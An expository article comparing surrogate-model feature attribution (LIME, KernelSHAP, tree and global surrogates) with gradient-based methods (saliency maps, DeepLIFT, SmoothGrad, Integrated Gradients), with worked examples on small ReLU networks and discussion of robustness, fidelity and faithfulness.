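# Surrogate models fitted to a neural network's outputs compared with gradient-based attribution: what each needs to see, and how robust its answers are

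## Two ways to explain a network's prediction

Feature attribution is part of explainable artificial intelligence, the field that looks for ways to show people why a machine-learning model produced its output. It scores each feature of an input by how much that feature contributed to one prediction. The features might be the patches of a photograph, the words of a product review or the letters of a DNA sequence. There are two common ways to get these scores for a neural network. One is to run the network on many altered copies of the input, fit a simple model to the results and read the scores off the simple model. The other is to trace the output back through the network's internal calculations.

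Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately built a bad image classifier to test whether attributions help people notice a classifier's flaws. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. They then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw attributions for the same ten images, only 3 still trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

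### The network as a function

Attribution methods treat a trained network as a function f that takes a list of features and returns one number. Many networks return a number for each class they can recognise, so the analyst has to pick one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the methods, uses the logit, the raw score for a class before the network converts its scores into probabilities. The number can also be the probability itself or, in biology, a predicted activity, such as how strongly a stretch of DNA switches on a gene. The choice matters because a class's probability can go up when only the scores of other classes have gone down. For that reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used raw scores in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* when they searched for the image that best represents a class.

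Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a network with two features that is small enough to work through by hand:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero, so ReLU(x) = max(x, 0).

Networks do their calculations in layers. A layer takes the numbers from the layer before it, multiplies them by weights, adds constants known as biases, and usually applies a simple non-linear function such as ReLU to each result. The numbers that come out are the layer's activations. The weights and biases together are the network's parameters, and training means adjusting them until the outputs fit the data. In the small network above, the first layer computes ReLU(x1) and ReLU(x2). The second layer multiplies the first of these by 1 and the second by −1, adds a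 bias of −1, and applies ReLU again. Larger networks repeat the pattern. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write a deep network in just this form, which for three layers comes to

f(x) = W3 φ(W2 φ(W1 x + b1) + b2) + b3

where each W is a table of weights, each b a list of biases and φ the non-linear function. They point out that the convolutional layers in image networks fit the same formula once the pixels are suitably rearranged.

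A forward pass is the calculation from input to output. At the point (3, 1), the first layer of the small network gives 3 and 1, the second gives 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and the last ReLU leaves the 1 unchanged, so f(3, 1) = 1. At (0, 0), the second layer gives −1, which the last ReLU turns into 0.

The gradient of f lists, for each feature, the rate at which the output changes when that feature moves by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. A backward pass computes these rates by working from the output to the input one layer at a time. At each layer, it multiplies the rates found so far by the rates at which that layer responds to the one before (the chain rule from calculus). A ReLU leaves the rate unchanged if its input was positive and makes it zero if its input was negative, because a small change to a negative input would leave the ReLU's output at zero. One backward pass gives the rates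 for all the features, even if there are a million. Training uses the same procedure to find the rate of change with respect to each parameter, so standard deep-learning software already includes it.

### Sharing out the output

Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution relative to a baseline, a second input used for comparison. For an input x with n features and a baseline x′, the attribution is a list of n numbers, where the i-th number is the contribution of the i-th feature to f(x). They justify the baseline by noting that when people blame something for an outcome, they compare the outcome with what would have happened without it. For image networks they suggest an all-black picture. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, got sensible results on DNA with two kinds of baseline, one containing the average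 frequencies of the four letters and the other made by shuffling the sequence itself. The same prediction can have different attributions under the two baselines.

The small network outputs 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). How should that increase of 1 be divided between x1 and x2?

Credit can be assigned by resetting each feature to its baseline value in turn and measuring how much the output falls, but the credits may not add up to the right total when features interact. Resetting x1 to 0 gives f(0, 1) = 0, so x1 seems to deserve a credit of 1. Resetting x2 to 0 gives f(3, 0) = 2, which is higher than the original output, so x2 seems to deserve −1. These credits add up to 0, but the total to be shared is 1. The features interact because the last ReLU keeps the output at 0 when x1 is 0, whether x2 is 0 or 1, while raising x2 from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 1 when x1 is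 3.

One could simply insist that the credits add up to 1, but infinitely many pairs of numbers do that. Wang and colleagues make the same observation in general terms: there are as many unknown scores as there are features and only one prediction to pin them down. Every attribution method therefore brings in some further rule, and different rules give different scores. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no method is free of assumptions. They also cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. (Rank correlation is 1 when two methods put the features in the same order and about 0 when the orders have nothing to do with each other.)

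### Fitting a simple model, or working backwards

The first method needs only query access, the ability to send inputs to a network and read its outputs. Customers who pay for predictions over the internet often have only this access. The analyst alters the input many times, records the network's outputs, and fits a surrogate model to these input-output pairs. The surrogate is simple enough to interpret directly. It is most often a weighted sum of the features, and its coefficients are the attribution. LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, fits such a sum and gives more weight to altered inputs that are close to the original.

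The altered inputs come from a distribution the analyst picks, called the neighbourhood. Fidelity is how well the surrogate reproduces the network's outputs on fresh samples from that neighbourhood. Analysts often report it as R squared, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a surrogate that does no better than always predicting the average output.

A surrogate can be fitted near one input, across the whole input space, or to a set of inputs designed to answer a particular question. *PoolParty*, which describes a software package for designing DNA sequences, gives an example using SpliceAI, a network that predicts where cells cut and rejoin RNA. The researchers inserted competing cut sites of varying strength at varying distances from a normal one and collected SpliceAI's predictions for the normal site. A simple model fitted to those predictions can then describe how the competing site's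 strength and distance affect them.

The second way needs access to the network's internals. A saliency map is the gradient of the output with respect to the input features, computed at a given input by a backward pass. DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues, also works backwards layer by layer, but it passes back differences in activation between the input and a baseline instead of rates of change. Sundararajan and colleagues describe these differences as "discrete gradients", so people usually group DeepLIFT with the gradient methods even though it is not strictly one. DeepSHAP uses the same kind of backward calculation to approximate Shapley values, which come from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is its contribution averaged over all the orders in which the features could be added.

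Surrogate methods take much more computation than a saliency map, which needs one forward and one backward pass. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) ran LIME and their own surrogate method, KernelSHAP, with 50,000 samples to explain a network that recognises handwritten digits.

Despite this the two routes can produce answers of the same form, which is what makes it possible to compare them number by number. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME, DeepLIFT and several other methods all amount to an additive model

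g(z) = φ0 + φ1 z1 + φ2 z2 + … + φM zM

in which each z is 1 if a feature has its actual value and 0 if it is missing or at its baseline, and each φ is that feature's score. For the small network with baseline (0, 0), a natural choice is φ0 = f(0, 0) = 0, and the question from before becomes what φ1 and φ2 should be. Plain saliency maps don't quite fit the mould. Their entries are rates of change, so there is no reason for them to add up to the output.

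### Where the methods came from

The oldest of these ideas combined the two approaches. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter, Harmeling and colleagues (2009) fitted a smooth approximation to a classifier and then took the gradient of the approximation. As with any surrogate, the quality of the explanation depended on the fit. With too much smoothing, the gradients no longer followed the classifier, and with very little, they vanished wherever the classifier was flat.

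Simonyan and colleagues introduced saliency maps for deep image networks in December 2013, taking the gradient directly from the network. LIME followed in February 2016. DeepLIFT first appeared in *Not Just a Black Box* in May 2016, but it is usually dated to 2017, when Shrikumar and colleagues published a fuller version with additional rules for separating positive from negative contributions. Lundberg and Lee introduced KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP together in May 2017. KernelSHAP is a surrogate with weights chosen to recover Shapley values, and DeepSHAP is an adaptation of DeepLIFT.

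### Robustness and faithfulness

People want attributions to be robust and faithful, and these properties are easy to confuse. Robustness is how little an attribution changes in response to changes that should not matter, and faithfulness is whether it matches what the network uses.

An explanation method can be stable without telling us anything about the network. For example, a method could give x1 and x2 half of the credit each, for every input and every network. These scores would stay the same however the input shifted, but they would contain no information about the network. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) makes this objection to its own measure of sensitivity, which is the largest change in an explanation within a given distance of the input. A constant explanation gets the best possible value on that measure, even though it may be nonsense.

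An abrupt change in attribution can also be correct. In the small network, f(3, 1.9) = 0.1 and f(3, 2.1) = 0. A small change in either feature changes the output at the first point but not at the second, because the last ReLU is inactive there. Scores meant to describe how the network responds at each point should therefore differ, even though the points are close together.

A faithful attribution also need not look sensible to a person. For the wolf classifier, the correct attribution highlights the snow, so someone who judged attributions by whether they pointed at the animal would have marked it as a failure. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that attributions are hard to test partly because odd-looking scores may come from a fault in either the method or the network.

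Researchers measure robustness to three kinds of change, the most studied being a small shift of the input. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) uses the criterion that two nearby points with similar labels should have similar explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, stress that the inputs must be nearby, since there is no reason to expect very distant inputs to share an explanation.

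A surrogate method draws its altered inputs at random, so a second run on the same input and network gives somewhat different scores. Lundberg and Lee repeated their estimates 200 times at each sample size to see how much the scores varied. A saliency map involves no random sampling, so it gives the same scores every time. DeepLIFT does too if its baseline is fixed. If the analyst instead averages over baselines made of randomly shuffled DNA sequences, as Shrikumar and colleagues sometimes did, a new set of shuffles can change the scores.

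The last is further training that leaves the network's performance the same. Sundararajan and colleagues note that a network often has more parameters than it needs, so training can end at different parameter values that compute exactly the same function. They argue that two networks that compute the same function should receive the same attributions, and they call this property implementation invariance. Equal performance is a weaker condition than computing the same function, because two networks can make equally many mistakes on a test set and still rely on different features. In that case, a faithful attribution has to change along with the network.

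## How a surrogate is fitted to a network's outputs

To fit a surrogate, an analyst has to choose the features, how to alter them, how to weight the altered inputs and what form the simple model takes, and then check the fit. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is the best-known version of this procedure. Engineers also use "surrogate" to mean a fast replacement for a slow simulation. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes that meaning from the one in explainable AI, where a person has to be able to read the surrogate.

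### Choosing the features and altering the input

The features in an explanation do not have to be the numbers the network receives. An image network takes three colour values for each pixel, but few people could make sense of a hundred thousand pixel scores, so LIME divides a photograph into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. Each patch gets a variable that is 1 when the patch is intact and 0 when it is grey. In text, each word gets a variable that is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is missing, even if the network turns words into lists of numbers. In a table of data, the features are usually the columns.

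A poor choice of features can make the true reason for a prediction impossible to express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tone belongs to the whole picture, so scores for the presence or absence of patches cannot represent it. Patches that are too large cause a milder problem. If one patch contains both a husky's paws and the snow under them, its score cannot show how much each contributed.

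LIME then draws patterns of 0s and 1s. For each pattern, it picks how many features to keep, with every number equally likely, and then picks that many at random. It turns the pattern back into an input, such as a review with some words missing, and runs the network on it. This produces a table in which each row holds one pattern and the network's output for it.

LIME alters several features at once, which matters when one feature can substitute for another. If either of two words is enough for a model to classify a review as positive, removing only one of them doesn't change the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues compared LIME with a procedure that removed words one at a time, and that procedure did much worse on decision trees for this reason.

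### Weighting the samples and fitting the model

LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is an altered input and z′ is its pattern of 0s and 1s. L adds up the squared differences between the network's outputs and the surrogate's, each multiplied by a weight π(z). The weight falls with the distance D between the altered input and the original input x:

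π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance for text and straight-line distance for images. The analyst also has to set σ, the kernel width. If σ is very large, an image with nearly every patch grey counts almost as much as one with a single grey patch, and the explanation is no longer local. If σ is very small, a handful of samples carry nearly all the weight, and the coefficients depend on which samples were drawn.

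Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. For a decision tree it could be the depth, and for a weighted sum it could be the number of nonzero coefficients. In the sparse version of LIME, the analyst sets a maximum number of features K, and Ω is infinite for any surrogate that uses more. Trying every set of K features would take far too long, so LIME uses a shortcut called K-Lasso. Lasso is a form of regression that penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. As the penalty shrinks, features enter the model a few at a time. LIME keeps K of them and refits their coefficients by least squares, without the Lasso penalty. A small K gives a short explanation but may leave out features that the network uses.

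Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the right features by applying it to models that were already interpretable. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews, so that each model used at most ten words for any review. With K set to 10, LIME found over 90% of those words on average. This is good evidence that LIME can find the important features in simple models, but none of the models was a neural network, and the test did not check the sizes of the surrogate's coefficients.

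A positive coefficient means that the output tends to be higher when the feature is present than when it is replaced. For classifiers, LIME fits a separate surrogate for each class. Google's Inception image network gave one photograph of an acoustic guitar a probability of 0.32 for "electric guitar", 0.24 for "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 for "Labrador". The surrogate for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, which helps explain the misclassification.

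### Solving the small network

The small network from the previous section has only two features, so sampling is unnecessary. With the input (3, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), the two features have four combinations of on and off. The table gives the network's output for each combination, along with the outputs of two linear surrogates.

| x1 | x2 | Network | Equally weighted fit | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
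| off (0) | off (0) | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| on (3) | off (0) | 2 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| off (0) | on (1) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| on (3) | on (1) | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |

If all four rows count equally, each coefficient is a difference between two averages. The output averages 1.5 with x1 on and 0 with x1 off, so x1 has a coefficient of 1.5. It averages 0.5 with x2 on and 1 with x2 off, so x2 has a coefficient of −0.5. The constant term is 0.25. Because the two features interact, no weighted sum can match all four outputs. The coefficient of −0.5 is the average of x2's effect with x1 on (−1) and with x1 off (0).

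LIME's weights give a different answer. If the original input has weight 1, each input with one feature off has weight 1/2, and the baseline has weight 1/4, the scores are about (1.33, −0.67). As the weights fall off more steeply, the scores approach (1, −1), the credits found earlier by resetting one feature at a time. All of these answers are calculated correctly, but they describe the network over different neighbourhoods. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a forerunner of the KernelSHAP paper, likewise found that LIME's exponential weights divide non-linear effects among features quite differently from KernelSHAP's.

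### KernelSHAP's weights

Lundberg and Lee choose the weights by first deciding what the scores should satisfy. The scores and the constant term should add up to the network's output. A feature that is missing from the input should get zero. If the network changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score should not fall. They show that only Shapley values meet all of these conditions. KernelSHAP keeps LIME's squared error, drops the complexity penalty and uses the weights

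π(z′) = (M − 1) / (C(M, s) · s · (M − s))

where M is the number of features, s is the number present and C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of M. These weights are largest when nearly all the features are present or nearly all are absent. With ten features, a combination of one or nine gets a weight of 0.1, and a combination of five gets about 0.0014.

When s is 0 or M, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite, so the surrogate must match the network exactly at the baseline and at the original input. This fixes the constant term and makes the scores add up to the difference between the two outputs. Software can build these conditions into the regression or, as *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) describes, replace the infinite weights with a large number such as a million.

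For the small network, the conditions are φ0 = 0 and φ1 + φ2 = 1. The two remaining combinations have a weight of 1/2 each, so KernelSHAP minimises

½(2 − φ1)² + ½(0 − φ2)²

Substituting φ2 = 1 − φ1 gives φ1 = 1.5 and φ2 = −0.5, the same scores as the equally weighted fit. Calculating the Shapley values directly from their definition also gives these scores. Adding x1 first raises the output by 2 and adding it second raises it by 1, for an average of 1.5. Adding x2 first changes nothing and adding it second lowers the output by 1, for an average of −0.5.

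The regression returns Shapley values, which are averages over orders, because its scores have the same total as Shapley values and the same gaps between features. The total is fixed, so the regression only has to determine the gaps. The gap between features i and j depends on how the output changes when j replaces i in combinations that contain i but not j. There are C(M − 2, s − 1) such combinations of size s, and multiplying that number by the weight always gives 1/M, so every size counts equally. With four features, for instance, there are 1, 2 and 1 of them for sizes 1, 2 and 3, with weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Shapley values also count every size equally, because a feature is equally likely to take any position in a random order. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) credits the original proof to Charnes and colleagues in 1988.

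An equally weighted fit treats all combinations of features alike, rather than all combination sizes. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) proves that its coefficients are Banzhaf values, another measure from game theory, in which a feature's score is its average contribution over all combinations of the other features. Banzhaf and Shapley values are always the same for two features, but with more features they can produce different rankings. Suppose a network outputs 1 when features A, B and C are all present, and adds 0.3 when D is present. The Shapley values are 1/3 each for A, B and C and 0.3 for D, so D ranks last. The Banzhaf values are 1/4 each for A, B and C and 0.3 for D, so D ranks first. The Banzhaf values add up to 1.05, while the network outputs 1.3 when all four features are present.

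The number of combinations doubles with each extra feature and passes a billion at 30, so in practice KernelSHAP solves the regression on a random sample of them. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) points out that the proof covers only the regression on all the combinations. Scores computed from a sample are estimates. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) uses the same approach to estimate Banzhaf values.

Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide up credit themselves. In one story, a patient's sickness score was 5 with only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, the Shapley values are 1 for each symptom, and the 30 participants' answers were much closer to these than to LIME's scores. Weights that fall steeply with distance from this patient would push the scores towards −3 each, which correctly describes what happens nearby, since removing either symptom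 raises the sickness score from 2 to 5. The study shows which division people find natural, but not which one best describes a network.

### What stands in for a removed feature

Surrogate methods do not use gradients, but they need assumptions that a plain gradient does not. One is about how to replace removed features, since most networks cannot take an input with features missing. Sarpong and Commey describe three common replacements: a fixed baseline value, values drawn from a reference set such as the training data (the marginal approach), or values that the missing features tend to have when the remaining features are as observed (the conditional approach). The marginal and conditional approaches agree in general only if the features are independent.

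The marginal and conditional approaches can give very different answers, for example if two columns in a table always hold the same value and the network reads only the first. The marginal approach describes what the network reads. It gives the second column zero credit because changing that column never changes the output. The conditional approach describes which columns carry the information the network relies on. It splits the credit equally between the two columns because knowing either one reveals the other.

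Lundberg and Lee define their scores with the conditional approach but estimate them with simpler methods. They can use marginal draws if they assume that the features are independent, and can replace each missing feature with its average if they also assume that the model is linear. Both assumptions are usually false for a deep network on real data.

Even a harmless-looking replacement affects the scores. If a patch of a photograph is already the grey that LIME uses for missing patches, removing it doesn't change the image, so the patch scores about zero even if the network depends on it being grey.

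The altered inputs may also look nothing like the data the network learned from. Photographs do not normally have grey patches, and sampling each column of a table separately can produce a five-year-old who has smoked for thirty years. Training does little to control what a network does with such inputs, so the surrogate may describe behaviour that never occurs in use. Sarpong and Commey list this among the common failures of attribution methods. A dishonest developer could also exploit it by building a model that recognises altered inputs and behaves differently on them. Galinkin (2022) notes in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* that people can build models to produce pleasing explanations that reveal nothing about how the model works.

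Conditional draws stay closer to real data, but the analyst must estimate how the features depend on each other, which is hard when there are many. Some variants of LIME train another model to generate more realistic inputs, so they need examples of the data as well as query access. *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement* (Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene) describes one that uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and rebuild it.

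### Checking whether a linear surrogate fits

The remaining assumption is that a weighted sum can describe the network near the input. This one is easy to check by measuring the surrogate's fidelity to the network, usually with R squared. For class labels, *Accurate and Intuitive Contextual Explanations using Linear Model Trees* (2020) uses the proportion of inputs on which the surrogate and the network give the same label.

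For the small network, the equally weighted fit has an R squared of 0.91 over the four combinations, so the interaction between x1 and x2 makes the fit only slightly less accurate. The sickness score has outputs of 0, 5, 5 and 2, and its best equally weighted linear fit is 2 plus 1 for each symptom, which predicts 2, 3, 3 and 4. The R squared of this fit is only 0.11, which indicates that the symptoms interact strongly. The symptoms' scores of 1 and 1 don't show this interaction.

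KernelSHAP's surrogate does even worse here. It has to match the network when all features are absent and when all are present, so it predicts 0, 1, 1 and 2. Its R squared is −0.78, which means that predicting the average every time would be more accurate. Its coefficients are still the exact Shapley values, since their definition does not require the function to be linear. Low fidelity therefore casts doubt on a LIME attribution, which is only meant to describe a good local approximation. For KernelSHAP, it means that adding up the scores of a few features is not a reliable way to predict what the network would do with only those features.

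R squared can be low when the network's output barely changes across the neighbourhood, because tiny errors are then large relative to that change. Even a perfect R squared doesn't rule out bad replacement values or unrealistic inputs, such as images with grey squares, because it is measured on the same kind of altered inputs used to fit the surrogate.

### Surrogates that are not linear

When a weighted sum fits badly, we can use a more flexible surrogate, such as a decision tree. A decision tree tests individual features in sequence and gives an output at each endpoint, or leaf, so it can represent that x2 matters only when x1 is on. For the small network, a tree with three leaves reproduces all four outputs.

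A tree can also memorise the network's answers. *LIMEtree* (2020) fitted trees to Inception v3, a later version of the same image network. With a correction to their predictions, trees that used about 56% of the available features on average could be guaranteed to match the network exactly on the image being explained. Trees with no depth limit matched it on all the altered images, as expected. Such a tree can give every data point its own leaf, which makes it a list of the network's answers that explains little.

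Some very high fidelity scores are hard to interpret. Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene (June 2026) tried several surrogates on classifiers that detect attacks on computer networks. Using 5,000 altered inputs per explanation, they found an R squared of about 1.000 for tree surrogates under several sampling distributions, while a linear surrogate fell as low as 0.047. They do not report a check on separate samples, so part of the trees' advantage may be memorisation. The classifiers were also decision trees, tree ensembles and a nearest-neighbour method, and tree surrogates can be expected to imitate tree-based classifiers well.

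Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, give more relevant results, since they explain a neural network with four hidden layers. Their surrogate is a decision tree rewritten as a small network. Its first layer has one unit for each question in the tree, which compares a feature with a threshold. The next layer has one unit for each leaf, and the output is the value of the leaf that the input reaches. They fit an ordinary tree to the altered inputs, convert it to this form and replace each sharp yes-or-no answer with a smooth curve. Training can then adjust all the thresholds together to bring the surrogate closer to the network. These are the average R squared values for their eight datasets:

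| Dataset | Linear | Decision tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Covertype | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 |
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

The linear surrogate explains less than a third of the variation on California Housing, where the neural decision tree is nearly perfect. But the linear surrogate is the best of the three on Ames Housing and easily beats the ordinary tree on Diabetes, probably because the network is close to linear around those inputs and a tree can only approximate a slope in steps. On Wine and Digits, even the best surrogate leaves more than 40% of the variation unexplained, so none of the three describes the network reliably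 there.

The extra flexibility has drawbacks. Smooth thresholds place an input partly in several leaves, so the path through the tree is no longer an exact rule. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos take the gradient of the surrogate to score each feature, much as Baehrens and colleagues did in 2009. The scores also varied more between runs on some datasets, especially Digits.

The analyst can also add products of features to the weighted sum. A term such as z1·z2 is 1 only when both features are present. For the small network, 2·z1 − z1·z2 reproduces all four outputs exactly. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, convert such a surrogate into one score per feature by dividing each product's coefficient equally among its features. Here x1 gets 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and x2 gets −0.5, the same Shapley values as before. They prove that this method gives the Shapley values whichever products the analyst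 includes, as long as the regression uses KernelSHAP's weights and all the combinations. The products can make estimates from a limited sample more accurate, and they show which features interact, but their number grows quickly with the number of features.

Tree surrogates have no such guarantee. According to *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, the Shapley values of a fitted tree model can differ from the network's even with unlimited queries, unless the method corrects for the trees' remaining errors. On an image network with 16 features and about 1,700 queries, trees with this correction had a mean squared error of 0.000010, compared with 0.000035 for an improved version of KernelSHAP.

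### One surrogate for the whole network

All the surrogates so far describe a network around one input, whereas a global surrogate imitates it over the whole input space. Global surrogates are the older idea. In 1996, twenty years before LIME, Craven and Shavlik published TREPAN, which builds a decision tree from a trained network's outputs. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) lists TREPAN, later methods that extract trees from deep networks, and a model-extraction method that can build a tree from any black-box model.

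*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) places these methods alongside distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". The student can be a tree. Training it on the teacher's probabilities instead of just its labels gives it more information per example, because the probabilities show whether a prediction was confident or narrow.

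A global surrogate gives people one model to study, and they can apply it to new inputs without querying the network again. But a small model then has to cover far more of the network's behaviour. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, show that restricting a surrogate to a smaller region allows a better trade-off between simplicity and fidelity. A tree with three levels of yes-or-no questions, like the one in *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023), has at most eight leaves. If each leaf gives a single value, the tree can produce at most eight different outputs, however complicated the network is.

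Average fidelity can also hide important failures. If a network labels 95% of transactions as honest, a surrogate that always outputs "honest" agrees with it 95% of the time but doesn't show how the network detects fraud. *Faithful to What?* (2025) reports a less extreme case. A linear surrogate for a network that predicts medical insurance costs had a fidelity score of 0.9186, but it predicted the actual costs less accurately than the network did. The small part of the network's behaviour that the surrogate missed was evidently useful for predicting costs.

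Proving that a surrogate matches a model on every input is much harder than testing it on samples. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* cites Vidal and Schiffer, who showed how to turn any tree ensemble, a model that combines the answers of many trees, into a single tree that computes exactly the same function. But deciding whether a given tree is equivalent to a given ensemble is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. For neural networks, analysts generally test surrogates on samples, and a surrogate that passes may still be wrong on untested inputs.

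Even so, an imperfect global surrogate can be more useful to people than a local explanation. Galinkin describes an experiment by Arora and colleagues in which participants edited hotel reviews to make BERT, a language model, less confident in its predictions. The coefficients of a linear model trained on BERT's predictions helped them, but explanations from LIME and from Integrated Gradients, a method that averages gradients between a baseline and the input, did not. Participants had to guess how BERT would respond to words not yet in the review, and a local explanation has no scores for those words.

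## How saliency maps, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP work

Saliency maps, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP all work backwards through the network's own calculation, so they need no fitted model.

### The slope at one point

At (3, 1), every ReLU in the small network receives a positive number, so the backward pass uses a slope of 1 for each. The second layer multiplies ReLU(x1) by 1 and ReLU(x2) by −1. Multiplying the slopes from output to input gives 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 for x1 and 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1 for x2, so the saliency map is (1, −1).

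As Wang and colleagues explain, Simonyan and colleagues justified this choice with a first-order Taylor expansion. Close to the input, the network behaves approximately like a weighted sum,

f(x) ≈ w · x + b

where w is the gradient. A saliency map is therefore also a linear model of the network, with coefficients taken from the slope at one point instead of a fit to samples. For the small network, the linear model is x1 − x2 − 1. It is exact around (3, 1), but at (0, 0) it gives −1 and the network outputs 0.

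In a colour photograph, each pixel has three slopes, one for each colour. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value. This gives one number per pixel, which is easy to display, but it hides the sign, so a pixel that lowers the score looks the same as one that raises it. In the small network, both features would get 1.

The slope of 1 for x1 also does not show how much of the output is due to x1 being 3. One simple remedy, called gradient × input, is to multiply each slope by the feature's value. *Algorithm Descriptions*, the guide to Captum, a software library of attribution methods, motivates this with a linear model, where a feature's coefficient times its value is exactly what the feature adds to the output.

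For the small network, which is not linear, gradient × input gives (3, −1). These scores add up to 2, but the output is 1. The difference is the second layer's bias of −1, which gradient × input does not assign to any feature.

Shrikumar and colleagues show that biases can also make gradient × input scores jump. For example, a single ReLU with a bias of −10 outputs 0 at x = 9.99, and x gets a score of 0. At x = 10.01 the output is only 0.01, but the score is 10.01 because the gradient has changed from 0 to 1.

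Saliency maps of photographs often look noisy, with high scores scattered over pixels that seem irrelevant. Guided backpropagation produces cleaner maps by discarding negative gradients at each ReLU during the backward pass. For the small network it gives (1, 0), so the negative effect of x2 disappears. Wang and colleagues list this inability to show negative influences as a clear drawback.

### Where the slope is zero

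A feature can be responsible for an output even though its slope is zero. Consider the network

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

The output is 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1). But at (1, 1) the ReLU's input is −1, so the ReLU is inactive and both slopes are zero. The saliency map and gradient × input are therefore both (0, 0). The output has saturated, meaning it no longer responds to small changes in the features.

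The zero slopes correctly describe the effect of small changes, but they don't show which features produced the output. The network outputs 0 with both features off and 1 otherwise, so resetting one feature at a time leaves the output at 1. Methods that also remove both features together detect their effect. For example, each feature's Shapley value is 0.5.

*Not Just a Black Box* points out that saturation matters for recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. Their memory units often use sigmoid or tanh functions, S-shaped curves that are almost flat at both ends. A unit at one of these ends can carry important information even though its gradient is close to zero.

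### Averaging gradients

One way to deal with an uninformative slope is to calculate the gradient at other points too. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x + εk)

Here ∇f is the gradient, n is the number of copies and each εk is random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on gradient methods, presents it mainly as a way to reduce visual noise in saliency maps.

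SmoothGrad helps with saturation only if the noise moves some copies of the input out of the flat region. In the saturated network, with σ = 0.5, about 8% of the copies have x1 + x2 below 1, where both slopes are 1, so SmoothGrad gives each feature a score of about 0.08. With σ = 1, the scores rise to about 0.24. The analyst has to choose σ, as with the kernel width in LIME, a closely related method. SmoothGrad's scores are average slopes, so, like a saliency map's scores, they need not add up to the output.

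Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, and then multiplies by the difference between the two:

IGi(x) = (xi − x′i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the small network's features move from (0, 0) to (3, 1). The gradient is (0, 0) for the first half of the line, where the last ReLU is inactive, and (1, −1) for the second half, where the ReLU is active. The average gradient is therefore (0.5, −0.5). Multiplying it by the change in each feature gives scores of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5. These add up to the output of 1, because summing the slopes along a path gives the total change in output. In the saturated network, each feature's slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so each feature gets 0.5.

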